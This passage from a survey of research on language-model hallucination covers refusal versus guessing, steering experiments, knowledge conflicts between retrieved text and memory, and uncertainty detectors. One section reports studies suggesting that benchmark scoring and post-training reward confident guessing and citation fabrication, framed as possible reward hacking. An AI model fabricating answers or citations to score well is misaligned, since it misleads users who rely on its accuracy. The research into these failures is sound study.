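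The architecture adds to the problem because the model's state at a name cannot include information from later words. In "Andrej Karpathy wrote the paper", a signal that the model computes at the name therefore cannot depend on which fact about him is needed. The whole question is available at later positions, but the model would need to check there whether it had retrieved that particular fact.

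Ferrando and colleagues' features also measure general familiarity, because they labelled an entity as known if the model got two attributes right, even if it got others wrong. Knowing one fact about an entity doesn't guarantee knowing another, since the Google DeepMind team found that different facts about Michael Jordan depended mostly on different neurons in Pythia.

Familiarity is still useful on average, because models know more about popular subjects. But in the study by Cheang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B was wrong on nearly half of the questions about even the most popular group, and a familiarity test would let it answer most of those questions. Refusal training did little to stop errors that came from false associations with popular subjects.

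### Models that answer by default

Not every model seems to decline by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some were about events after the model's training data ended. Others were about earlier facts, well known or obscure, such as who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony.

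The model gave 235 right answers and 402 wrong ones, and declined 147 times. It declined only on questions about events after the cutoff, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. On the obscure earlier facts, it was wrong about two thirds of the time and never declined. This model seems to decline in response to recent dates, but not to gaps in its knowledge of the past.

Kazei also searched a sparse autoencoder's features. One feature that makes the word "As" more likely was active on every refusal, because the refusals nearly always began with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei found no comparable feature for wrong answers, and concludes that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default, the reverse of what earlier studies reported for Gemma 2 and Haiku. Because the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the model's states, the missing feature is weak evidence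 on its own, and the pattern of refusals is more persuasive.

A comparison of three models gives the clearest evidence that models with about the same knowledge can differ in their willingness to answer. Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B all answered 30% to 32% of the questions correctly. When they did not correctly answer a question about events after the cutoff, Llama declined 97.5% of the time and Qwen only about a third of the time, with Gemma in between. Kazei suggests that post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, sets whether a model answers or declines by default. Llama 3's developers had trained it to refuse questions that it tended to answer confidently and wrongly.

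Models also differ in this way when people ask about little-known names. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) describes one group of models that often says it doesn't know the person and another that always writes a confident biography.

Steering changed Qwen's behavior less completely than the Gemma results would suggest. Kazei took 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and pushed its internal state towards refusal, with a vector slightly shorter than the state itself. The reply opened like a refusal in 97% of cases but was a real refusal in only 30%. In the other cases, it might begin "As of 2024" and then give an answer anyway. Forcing the model to begin with a refusal's opening words, without changing its internal state, led to about as many real refusals.

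Ferrando and colleagues measured the near-100% refusal rate in Gemma 2 2B by searching for common refusal phrases, so some of the replies they counted may have started like refusals and gone on to answer. Kazei steered the same model with a different direction and judged the whole reply. At a very high steering strength, 87% of the wrong answers became refusals. At strengths below the length of the model's own state, 30% to 40% did.

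Pushing Qwen strongly away from refusal turned 77% of 30 refusals into wrong answers, while 93% of a separate set of right answers stayed right. Suppressing refusal therefore mostly added guesses and uncovered little hidden knowledge, as we would expect if the decision to answer is largely separate from recall.

### Signals that come too late or have too little effect

A model can register that something is unfamiliar and still make up an answer. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two perfectly. Yet the model made up answers to about 70 of 100 questions about invented things.

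The output of one attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.99, which suggests that the model detects more than an odd spelling. Invented names alone would not show this, because names like "Norlandia" sound made up and the probe might have picked up on their form.

The researchers also found a sparse autoencoder feature that was active on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones. Multiplying its activity by up to 50 did not change how often the model refused. This seems to contradict the earlier steering result in the same model, but the two features came from different depths. The separation scores of Ferrando's group peaked around layer 9, leaving many later layers to act on the signal. The feature that failed was in layer 22 of 26. A late feature could accurately reflect what the model has recognised but have little influence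 on what it does, though nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

Galeone and colleagues compared the direction that detects invented entities with one that promotes the opening words of a refusal. Their cosine similarity was 0.12, where 1 would mean the same direction and about 0.02 is typical of unrelated ones. The similarity was almost the same before and after the model's training as an assistant. When they steered the model along the detection direction alone, it refused 13% of the time on plausible-sounding inventions such as the "Treaty of Valmora". When they turned the steering direction 15 degrees towards refusal, that rose to 60%.

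Timing may be another reason that models fail to decline. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their measure is

Δ = (highest logit among tokens that begin an answer) − (highest logit among tokens that begin a refusal)

A positive Δ means that the model leans towards answering. Δ resembles Karim and colleagues' GateGap, but it compares answering with declining instead of one kind of answer with everything else. The sign of Δ before the first word matched whether the model then answered or declined in 97.6% of cases. On questions with no available answer, Δ was still positive 27% of the time, ranging from 11% for one model to 41% for another.

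To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues gave every attention head and MLP layer an adjustable gate. They trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then pushed all the gates open or closed to see which resisted. About 5% of the components mattered in a typical model. Those that promoted answering tended to be in earlier layers. Those that promoted declining tended to be in later layers and were often too weak to reverse the effect of the earlier ones.

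Strengthening the components that favour declining by a factor of up to three reduced wrongly attempted answers from 30% to 20%, but raised unnecessary refusals from 32% to 42%. A small classifier that read the same components reduced unnecessary refusals to 13% and improved the accuracy of the decision whether to answer by about 12 percentage points. The components therefore contained information about whether a question was answerable that the model did not fully use.

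The labels for the two groups are too simple, though. Removing the parts that supposedly favour answering made models switch from declining to answering far more often than from answering to declining. Those parts seem to help distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones as well as push towards an answer. The study covered questions with no definite answer and passages that lacked the needed information, but not wrong answers to answerable questions, so it does not show whether the same late correction operates when a model is asked for a Karpathy paper.

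### Tests that reward guessing

Developers could train models to decline more often, but the tests they use to compare models discourage this. Kalai and colleagues, whose theory explains why base models get arbitrary facts wrong, argue that such errors survive later training partly because of how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than declining, even a birthday picked at random with a 1 in 365 chance.

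This rule favors guesses in the right category. If a question asks for a country, naming a month scores no better than declining, but naming any plausible country might earn a point, so a model that has learned only the category should still guess.

Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai's group examined, nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gives only partial credit. They propose telling models in the prompt how confident they should be before they answer. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and the expected score of a guess is

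p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score of guessing is positive only when p is greater than t. The table shows this score at three levels of confidence. Declining always scores zero.

| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Lose 1 point if wrong (t = 0.5) | Lose 3 points if wrong (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

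*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

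They also tested a simple way to reduce errors on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and declined if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, however, the models chose the better of the two answers instead of declining, so the improvement in that case came from a different method.

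Telling the models the scoring rule did not by itself make them cautious enough. When a wrong answer lost three or nine points, all four models had negative scores without the consistency check, so they would have done better by declining every question. Rules that reward guessing therefore don't fully explain why the models guess. Their estimates of their chances of being right may have been wrong, or training may have produced a tendency to answer that changing the rules did not fully remove.

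The mathematics of the argument is hard to dispute, but the claim that past benchmarks made today's models guess needs other evidence. A scoring rule affects a model only if developers train or select models to do well on it, and the experiment shows only which method each rule would favour.

Changing the reward during training is a more direct test. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. This shows that incentives can change how often a model guesses, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in released models comes from incentives.

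*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that scoring encourages guessing but argues that fundamental limits guarantee some hallucination anyway. Kalai and colleagues say errors are inevitable only for base models, because a system could avoid them by answering from a fixed database and declining everything else. The disagreement is partly about what we expect a model to do. No model can know every birthday, but it can decline to guess the ones it doesn't know if its users accept more refusals.

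*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), a pre-registered study, tests the incentive account in another way. It compared twelve versions of open models from different stages of training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations also raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models, a difference of about 48 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the rise.

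Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, without checking whether the citations existed. The model scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. An evaluator who counts sources without checking them would reward fabrication in the same way. But Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and the results did not show this. The models might instead have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to supply references they could not recall. Naboulsi concludes that the incentive explanation is possible but unproven.

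Post-training made Haiku decline the question about Batkin, but it made these open models invent more citations. Both can happen because post-training teaches a model to comply with requests and also to refuse some of them, and developers balance the two differently. A model that refuses more often may still answer when it lacks a fact. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, found that the smaller model's refusals on a set of mostly harmless requests rose from 3.6% to 81.5% during the later stages of training, but hallucination on short questions about real entities did not improve.

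## When supplied text gives only the category or a rival entity

A common remedy for missing knowledge is to put the facts in the prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds relevant documents and the model answers from them. But a document may give only the category of the answer, or it may name a different entity from the one the model learned in training. In either case, the model can choose the wrong entity from the right category.

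### Pages that name only the family

In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) studied supplied text that gives only the category of the answer. In one example, the question is which disease the drug lovastatin treats. The expected answer is a particular inherited form of hyperlipidemia (high levels of fat in the blood), but the page describes lovastatin only as a treatment for hyperlipidemia. That description is accurate and rules out most diseases, but it does not identify the form.

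"Right Schema, Wrong Specifics" uses 856 multiple-choice questions written from PrimeKG, a database that links drugs to the diseases they treat and the diseases that make them unsafe. Each question comes with text from the drug's Wikipedia article and medical abstracts. The text names the correct disease in 300 questions, only a broader disease family in 256, and neither in 300. The options are five diseases and "Not enough information to tell". Where possible, the wrong diseases are close relatives of the correct one, so the family name alone cannot rule them out.

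All three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered wrongly far more often with family-only pages than with silent ones. On questions about what a drug treats, Qwen2.5-7B was wrong 26.0% of the time with family-only pages and 2.2% with silent ones. The figures were 38.6% and 21.7% for OLMo 2 7B, and 37.8% and 16.3% for Granite 3.1 8B.

Some of this gap comes from differences between the facts in each group rather than from the page, so Rayeed and colleagues used two controls. First, their main analysis and the figures above include only the 481 questions whose wrong options were all close relatives of the disease (106 with the disease named, 215 family-only and 160 silent). They excluded the rest because, when a disease had too few relatives, they had filled the remaining options with random diseases, which made some questions easier. Second, they asked every question without a page.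 The table shows the results as percentages of questions.

| Model | Page | Wrong, without page | Wrong, with page | Declined, without page | Declined, with page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Family-only | 32.6 | 18.1 | 32.1 | 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Silent | 15.6 | 2.5 | 59.4 | 83.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Family-only | 56.7 | 44.7 | 6.5 | 18.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Silent | 51.2 | 24.4 | 11.2 | 45.0 |
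| Granite 3.1 8B | Family-only | 33.0 | 26.5 | 34.0 | 43.3 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | Silent | 26.2 | 10.0 | 47.5 | 75.0 |

Even without a page, the models declined the family-only questions less often and got more of them wrong. Reading a page of either type made every model more cautious. The effect of the family name is therefore

Δ = (average change after reading a family-only page) − (average change after reading a silent page)

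Averaged over the three models, silent pages raised the share of declined questions by 28.5 percentage points and family-only pages raised it by 14.7, so Δ was −13.8 points. Compared with silent pages, family-only pages led to 7.7 points more wrong answers and 6.1 points more right ones, although the rise in right answers was not quite statistically significant. If the models had picked at random among five related diseases, only about a fifth of these extra answers would have been right. The family name may therefore have helped the models use partial knowledge, while also making them too willing to answer.

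Qwen2.5-7B has the most striking gap in wrong answers but the weakest evidence that the page caused it. Its Δ for declining was −1.1 points, and its wrong answers fell by about 14 points with family-only pages and 13 with silent ones. But subtracting one drop from the other may understate the effect, because the model gave few wrong answers to the silent questions to begin with. Silent pages eliminated 84% of its wrong answers, while family-only pages eliminated 44%.

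In a second experiment, Rayeed and colleagues kept the facts the same. They took 130 questions whose page named the disease and made two versions of each page, one replacing the disease with its family name and the other deleting every sentence that mentioned the disease. Models declined to answer 17.4 percentage points less often with the family name than with the sentences deleted, but most of the extra answers were right (12.3 points, against 5.1 wrong). Models answered questions about these better-documented facts fairly well even without a page. Deleting a sentence also removes any other clues in it, so the family name may not account for the entire difference.

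The family name seems to raise P(attempt), the probability in the earlier formula that the model tries to answer, more than the model's knowledge justifies. The effect was strongest for small families, perhaps because a model treats a short list of candidates as an answer. The rate of declining fell by about 17 or 18 points for families of up to 20 diseases, but by only 6.5 points for larger families, which was not significant.

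This experiment can't show how often such errors name the right kind of thing, because every wrong option was a related disease. In a smaller test of 120 questions without answer options, no model named the exact disease from a page that gave only the disease family. Depending on the model, between 17.5% and 45.0% of the answers gave just the family, such as "hyperlipidemia", which is true but too broad. Models may therefore have chosen some of the wrong entities in the main test only because the format required a specific disease.

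Incomplete answer lists also inflate the error count here. For the antibiotic moxifloxacin, the page gave only pneumonia as a use, and the database's answer was *Klebsiella* pneumonia. Two models chose Legionnaires' disease, which the drug treats but the database doesn't list.

The same pattern appeared in 900 questions about which species eat, hunt, parasitise or pollinate which others. According to one page, the caterpillars of the American painted lady butterfly feed on plants of the genus *Antennaria*, among others. All five answer options were species in that genus. All three models declined to answer without the page, but when given it, OLMo and Granite each chose a wrong species, while Qwen still declined. Overall, family-only pages led to 11.6 points more wrong answers than silent pages did, after the same adjustment, but only 2.7 points more right ones. When models answered from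 a family-only page, they were right 22% to 28% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

Neither an instruction to decline nor a larger model solved the problem. Telling models to decline when the page named only a broad category raised declining by 15.2 points on these family-only pages, but also by 14.0 points on silent pages and 9.1 points on pages that named the answer. The larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, was right in 58.4% of the answers it gave from family-only pages, about the same as the 7-billion-parameter version.

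Even when given a list of the diseases in the family, Qwen2.5-7B chose one linked to the drug for only 35.9% of 410 facts. Always choosing the most studied disease in the list, regardless of the drug, was right for 46.8%. As with other answer priors, a default can be more accurate than a model's attempt to use its knowledge of the subject.

### Planting a rival answer

In the second case, the text names an entity that conflicts with the model's memory. Studies of this case can show whether a model checks that a supplied answer is the right kind of thing, and whether its own answer is still available when it gives the supplied one. They can't show how often models would make a right-category error unprompted, or which entity they would choose, because researchers usually plant the false answer.

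Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, developed a method that later work has widely adopted. They replaced the answer to a question wherever it appeared in the supporting passage, using either the same type of answer or a different type. The types were person, place, organisation, date and number. For a question about who guards the gates of heaven, the same-type version replaced Saint Peter with another person, such as the fashion designer Mary Quant, and the different-type version used something like the United Nations.

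They mainly tested T5, a text-generating model from Google, after training it to answer questions from retrieved passages. They kept only questions that it answered correctly from the original passage, and measured

memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + planted answers)

When the answer in a passage was replaced with another entity of the same type, T5 often kept its original answer. A passage about the First World War said that the United States had declared war on Taiwan, but T5 still answered Germany. Larger versions did this more often. For questions seen in training, or whose answers had appeared in training, the ratio rose from below 15% with 60 million parameters to at least 50% with 11 billion.

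The different-type replacements test whether the category acts as a filter. When the right answer was a date or number and the planted one was a name, the ratio was at least 83%, so T5 mostly rejected the wrong kind of answer. T5 was more likely to give a planted answer of the wrong kind when the right answer was a person, place or organisation. The category was therefore a coarse filter, since T5 gave one sort of name in place of another more often than it gave a number in place of a name.

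The model also needed a learned answer to fall back on, since detecting that a passage offers the wrong kind of entity does not supply the right one. On questions whose answers had not appeared in training, the ratio was low for every combination of types.

The odd wording of the edited passages is another possible explanation. Human readers judged only 16% of the different-type replacements grammatical, compared with 84% of the same-type ones, so the broken grammar, rather than the category, may have affected T5's answers. Two answers of the same type can also differ a great deal in plausibility. *Task Matters* (2025) sorts contradictions by how readily a person would believe them. The claim that Mars's gravity caused the grooves on its moon Phobos may contradict what a model has learned, but it fits common sense.

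The answers that were neither original nor planted are closest to the pickleball error, because nobody chose them in advance. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of these for each type of replacement. In 47.5% of the same-type cases and 65% of the different-type ones, the model had made up an answer that was not in the passage. In one case, the passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" instead of "The Crazy Chicken", and T5 answered "the oiled bird". That answer could translate a Spanish name, as the question required, but it comes from neither the passage nor the correct answer. The samples are small, and the researchers sorted the answers by source, not by whether they were the right kind.

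Training can reduce a model's reliance on memory. When Longpre and colleagues added passages with same-type replacements to the training data, the ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9% on new questions with familiar answers. Accuracy on unedited passages rose from 32.9% to 40.0% for questions with unfamiliar answers. The model had therefore learned its preference for memory at least partly from training passages, some of which did not contain the answer.

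### Attention heads for stored and supplied answers

Earlier studies of newer models divided influential attention heads into memory heads, which promote the stored answer, and context heads, which promote the answer given in the text. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found that this division depends on the prompt. They tested a small Gemma model on capital cities, using prompts with no conflict, a single false sentence, or a coherent paragraph supporting the false answer.

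They switched off components one at a time and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. Two of the four heads they ranked highest on the single-sentence prompts had the opposite effect on the paragraph prompts. Switching off one of them raised the probability of the supplied answer by 13 points on the single-sentence prompts but lowered it by 17 points on the paragraph prompts.

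Interventions also interfered with one another. On the paragraph prompts, altering the three most effective components together raised the probability of the stored answer from 3% to 24%, but altering ten raised it only to 14%. Changing an early head changes the input to later ones, which may then behave differently.

Their method, JuICE (short for "Just Run Twice"), works around this problem in three steps:

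1. Find a few heads that shift the answer in the desired direction on every kind of prompt.
2. Run the model normally and save those heads' outputs.
3. Run it again, adding scaled copies of the saved outputs.

The table shows how often Gemma gave the true answer on average across six relations, including athletes' sports, authors of books and company founders.

| Prompt | Unmodified | Told to use memory | JuICE |
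|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.1% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| One false sentence | 11.3% | 29.6% | 75.3% |
| False paragraph | 0.2% | 10.5% | 73.4% |

With JuICE, the model recalled nearly as many facts when the text contradicted them as it did without a conflict, so it must still have had most of the right answers when it gave the false ones from the text. In the Batkin case, by contrast, there was apparently no sport to recover. JuICE can also steer a model toward the text. On five datasets where the text held the desired answer, it raised Gemma's average accuracy from 45.0% to 66.2%.

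The researchers could choose the heads using just four examples about capitals and still change answers about sports and authors, so the heads' effect is not tied to one category of answer. This supports the idea that a model's choice between sources is partly separate from its choice of category. However, both competing answers always belonged to the right category, so the experiment can't show whether the model would still name a country if the text offered a month instead.

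Li and colleagues also showed mathematically how one head can favour either source. They built a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, in which the second head both copies from the text and recalls stored facts. Which answer wins depends on

(score of supplied answer) / (score of stored answer) = (exp(C₁) × C₃) / (exp(C₂) × C₄)

where

- C₁ and C₂ measure how strongly the head attends to the supplied answer and to the subject;
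- C₃ and C₄ measure how strongly it promotes the answer it copies and the answer it recalls.

If the ratio is above 1, the model gives the supplied answer. If C₃ equals C₄ and C₁ is larger than C₂ by 1, the supplied answer scores about 2.7 times as high. Changing the prompt can therefore change the answer by altering the head's attention, even though the model still stores the fact. This is a toy model, but it shows that conflicting answers do not require separate heads.

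JuICE can also select between two conflicting values when both come from training. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports success rates on synthetic biographies from about 84% for Qwen3-4B to 99% for OPT-2.7B. This suggests that the method can select among competing answers more generally, not just between memory and text.

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, used a single steering vector to make a model rely more or less on supplied text. They computed the vector as the average difference between the model's internal states on sentences that stated a false fact about a subject and its states on sentences that mentioned the same false answer in an unrelated setting.

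Without the vector, the planted sentence led Gemma 2 2B to copy the false answer almost every time. Adding the vector at that answer's position restored the true answer in up to 66% of cases on PopQA. The vector reduced the model's attention to the planted answer and increased its attention to the subject, as we would expect if the model returned to ordinary recall. The same method restored only 25% of the true answers in a smaller model, OLMo 2 1B.

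In the opposite test, the planted answer appeared in a vague sentence that did not mention the subject, such as one saying that official logs include an entry for it. Reversing the vector at a tenth of the strength made Gemma give that answer in up to 34% of cases. Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall. Inducing copying took a weaker intervention, did less damage to the model's fluency and worked at several positions in the prompt, while restoring recall worked only at the planted answer. However, inducing copying had a lower peak success rate than restoring recall.

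Half of the planted answers in the main test were of a different type from the true one. The overall results combine these with the same-type answers, so they can't show again whether the category acts as a filter. The researchers also kept only questions for which the models would give both the true and the planted answer, and told the models to copy an answer from the text if it contained one. The results therefore show that small models can copy an answer of the wrong type when instructed to, but not how often they would otherwise have rejected it because of its type.

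### Changes in the prompt

Ordinary changes to a prompt can shift the balance as much as these interventions do. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models by stating, for example, that Poland's capital is London and then asking for the capital. In Qwen3-14B, switching between a plain question and a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of answers drawn from memory by 95 percentage points.

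Replacing the false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens raised the probability of the supplied answer in all 31 models. Unrelated text had less consistent effects. Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's share of supplied answers from 29% to 93%, but lowered the share in some Ministral and Qwen3 models. A result from one prompt and one model can therefore be very misleading about models in general.

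Larger models tended to rely more on memory, but the effect of further training varied by model family. This training raised the share of remembered answers by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 and lowered it by 12.7 points in Qwen3.

Fouilhé and colleagues also asked for each fact without any conflicting text. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name any of the books' authors. When these models gave the planted author, they had no stored answer that conflicted with it, so the result is little evidence of how they resolve conflicts. It does show that a model without a stored answer will readily give a supplied name of the right kind.

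The strength of the stored fact matters too, at least for some models. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), a Llama model followed the text 84.6% of the time when it was least certain of the fact and 53.8% when it was most certain. All five models in the study showed a similar trend. But Fouilhé and colleagues found that how often a country is mentioned in text had almost no relation to how much Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B relied on memory. Even rare countries may appear often enough in these models' training data for their capitals to be stored securely, or the general word frequencies that Fouilhé and colleagues used may differ from those in the training data.

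### Models that restore what they remember

The errors are easiest to see when a model is told to use only the supplied data. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak topics and asked them to turn each list into sentences. Some lists were true, but in others they had replaced subjects and objects at random with different entities of the same type, or with fictional ones.

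One list gave 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain. Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true year, although the instructions required it to preserve all values exactly. This is a clear example of a model replacing a supplied value with one of the same kind from memory. A model can also reject a value because it conflicts with a related fact. In another case, Llama 4 Scout rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because the date was before his birth.

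Such cases were rare. An AI judge rated the text from counterfactual lists only 0.049 points less faithful than the text from true ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. The two largest models added or substituted an entity in 0.7% of outputs when they had classified the list as counterfactual and in 0.6% when they had classified it as true. Telling the models to treat the data as authoritative and not correct it made almost no difference.

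Even this small penalty may partly come from the judge. The main judge, Kimi K3, scored true lists 0.35 points higher than human annotators did, but counterfactual lists only 0.16 points higher, a difference larger than the penalty. With a less accurate judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, the penalty was 0.177 points. Obscure local facts may also produce less conflict than famous ones, since the models had weaker memories of them.

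An earlier study, *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025), produced more obvious conflicts by using famous people. It told 14 models that each person lived in the wrong country, then asked where the person lived. When told that George Washington lives in India, Llama-3-70B apologised, called the statement incorrect and said that he had lived in the United States. Across 13 languages, models replaced the supplied answer with a remembered one more often in English, French, Swahili and Turkish, where they were also better at recalling facts. Better recall helps a model answer questions correctly, but it also gives the model more answers to substitute for the supplied ones.

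A reader can see that Llama openly corrected the false statement about Washington, but might never notice that the year in a sentence about a battle differs from the source. Both answers are true, so they are errors only because the task was to report the supplied data. Anyone who counted right-category errors without considering the instructions would mark both answers as correct.

Models can override supplied text without having a conflicting fact in memory. Aggarwal and colleagues gave Mistral-7B a text saying that Li Wei lives in Russia and Sergey lives in China, then asked who lives in Russia. It answered that neither did, because Li Wei is a Chinese name. The text didn't specify which Li Wei it meant, so the model could not have memorized where this person lived. An association between names and countries must have outweighed the text.

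A remembered fact can also enter partway through otherwise sound reasoning. *Large Language Models Still Face Challenges in Multi-Hop Reasoning with External Knowledge* (2024) edited the supporting text for multiple-choice questions, replacing the correct answer with one of the wrong options. Whenever a model still gave the original answer, it had followed the expected steps but inserted the true fact, which the text no longer contained. The steps were right even though the entity did not match the text, much as the category is right in a right-category error.

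It is less clear how processing inside a model leads it back to memory. In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied models that had sufficient facts in graphs or tables. They found that hallucinations consistently occurred when the MLP layers' representations diverged from the supplied facts, while the role of attention varied more between tasks. This is compatible with the success of interventions on attention heads, because a model could copy the supplied fact to the right position and still lose it in later processing.

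## Detecting a wrong entity of the right kind

A reader can easily miss a right-category error, but automatic detectors can compare several answers to the same question, read the model's internal states, or look the answer up. Checking the category would not distinguish basketball from tennis, because both are sports.

### What the detector has to measure

Many detectors measure a model's uncertainty, usually by its entropy, which is the average surprise of its answers in bits. If every possible answer belongs to exactly one category, entropy splits into two parts:

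H(answer) = H(category) + H(answer given category)

The first part is uncertainty about the kind of answer, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the kind. The formula fails if categories overlap, as when "Jordan" could be a country or a person.

In two invented cases, the model is certain to name a sport, so H(category) is zero. In the first, it gives ten sports a probability of 0.10 each, and the entropy is log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. In the second, it gives tennis 0.95 and splits the rest equally among nine other sports, for an entropy of about 0.44 bits. A detector that flags high entropy catches the first case but misses the second if tennis is the wrong answer. No other calculation on these probabilities would reveal the error, because a model that was right about tennis could produce the same numbers.

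Splitting the entropy helps little in practice. When a model nearly always names the right kind of thing, almost all of its uncertainty is about which entity to name, so a general measure of uncertainty works nearly as well.

AUROC also combines the two kinds of error. It is the probability that a detector gives a random error a higher score than a random correct answer, so the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by each kind's share of the errors. If 90% of errors are right-category errors with an AUROC of 0.75, and the rest are wrong-category errors with an AUROC of 0.95, the overall AUROC is 0.77. A published AUROC may therefore be close to the AUROC for right-category errors, but only if most errors in the test were of that kind.

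### Comparing repeated answers

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured uncertainty by asking a model the same question again. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers go in one group if each implies the other, which a language model or a similar tool decides.
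3. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

"Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If six of ten answers are tennis and four are golf, the semantic entropy is about 0.97 bits. If all ten are tennis, it is zero.

The method needs no labelled examples of errors. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on six open models and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and simple mathematics. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

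The semantic entropy paper includes an example of a right-category error. When asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly named one mutant form of the protein KRAS and sometimes named another. Semantic entropy detects this variation but doesn't measure whether the answers share a category, so it would be just as high if they were a sport, a team and a month.

Farquhar and colleagues call wrong answers that vary at random "confabulations", while Kim and colleagues use the word for errors that no rewording corrects. Farquhar and colleagues' method is not suited to errors a model has learned from its training data and makes consistently. In the invented case with tennis at 0.95, all ten answers would be tennis about 60% of the time, giving a semantic entropy of zero. The method can also flag correct answers. For example, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as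 different answers for the launch of a television service.

### Probes at the answer

A probe reads the model's internal states, so in principle it could catch errors that the output probabilities don't reveal. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that a probe's success depends heavily on where it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford", the word that determines whether the reply is correct.

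They let four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer freely, excluded refusals, and compared the remaining answers with reference answers. They then trained linear probes to predict which answers were wrong. The table gives the AUROC on TriviaQA.

| Where the probe reads | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 |
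| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 |

At the end of the question, the model has not yet written an entity. A probe applied at that point presumably detects whether the model tends to get such questions right, which depends partly on whether the subject is familiar. Much of the probe's score at the exact answer could come from the same signal.

Another experiment in the paper is harder to explain as the probe detecting an unfamiliar subject. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and had the probe choose the one most likely to be correct. Because all 30 answered the same question, a signal that the subject was unfamiliar would not help it choose between them. The probe's choices still raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions, including some that Mistral usually got wrong. This is good evidence that the internal states contain information about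 the particular entity. The experiment is not quite a test of right-category errors, because the researchers did not check whether the rejected answers were the right kind of thing.

Orgad and colleagues found that probes transferred poorly between tasks. Probes trained on one of ten datasets and tested on the others rarely did better than a simple measure based on the logits. They transferred better between datasets that all required factual recall, such as trivia and film roles. A probe may therefore work on some new relations, but the study did not test this by holding out one relation at a time.

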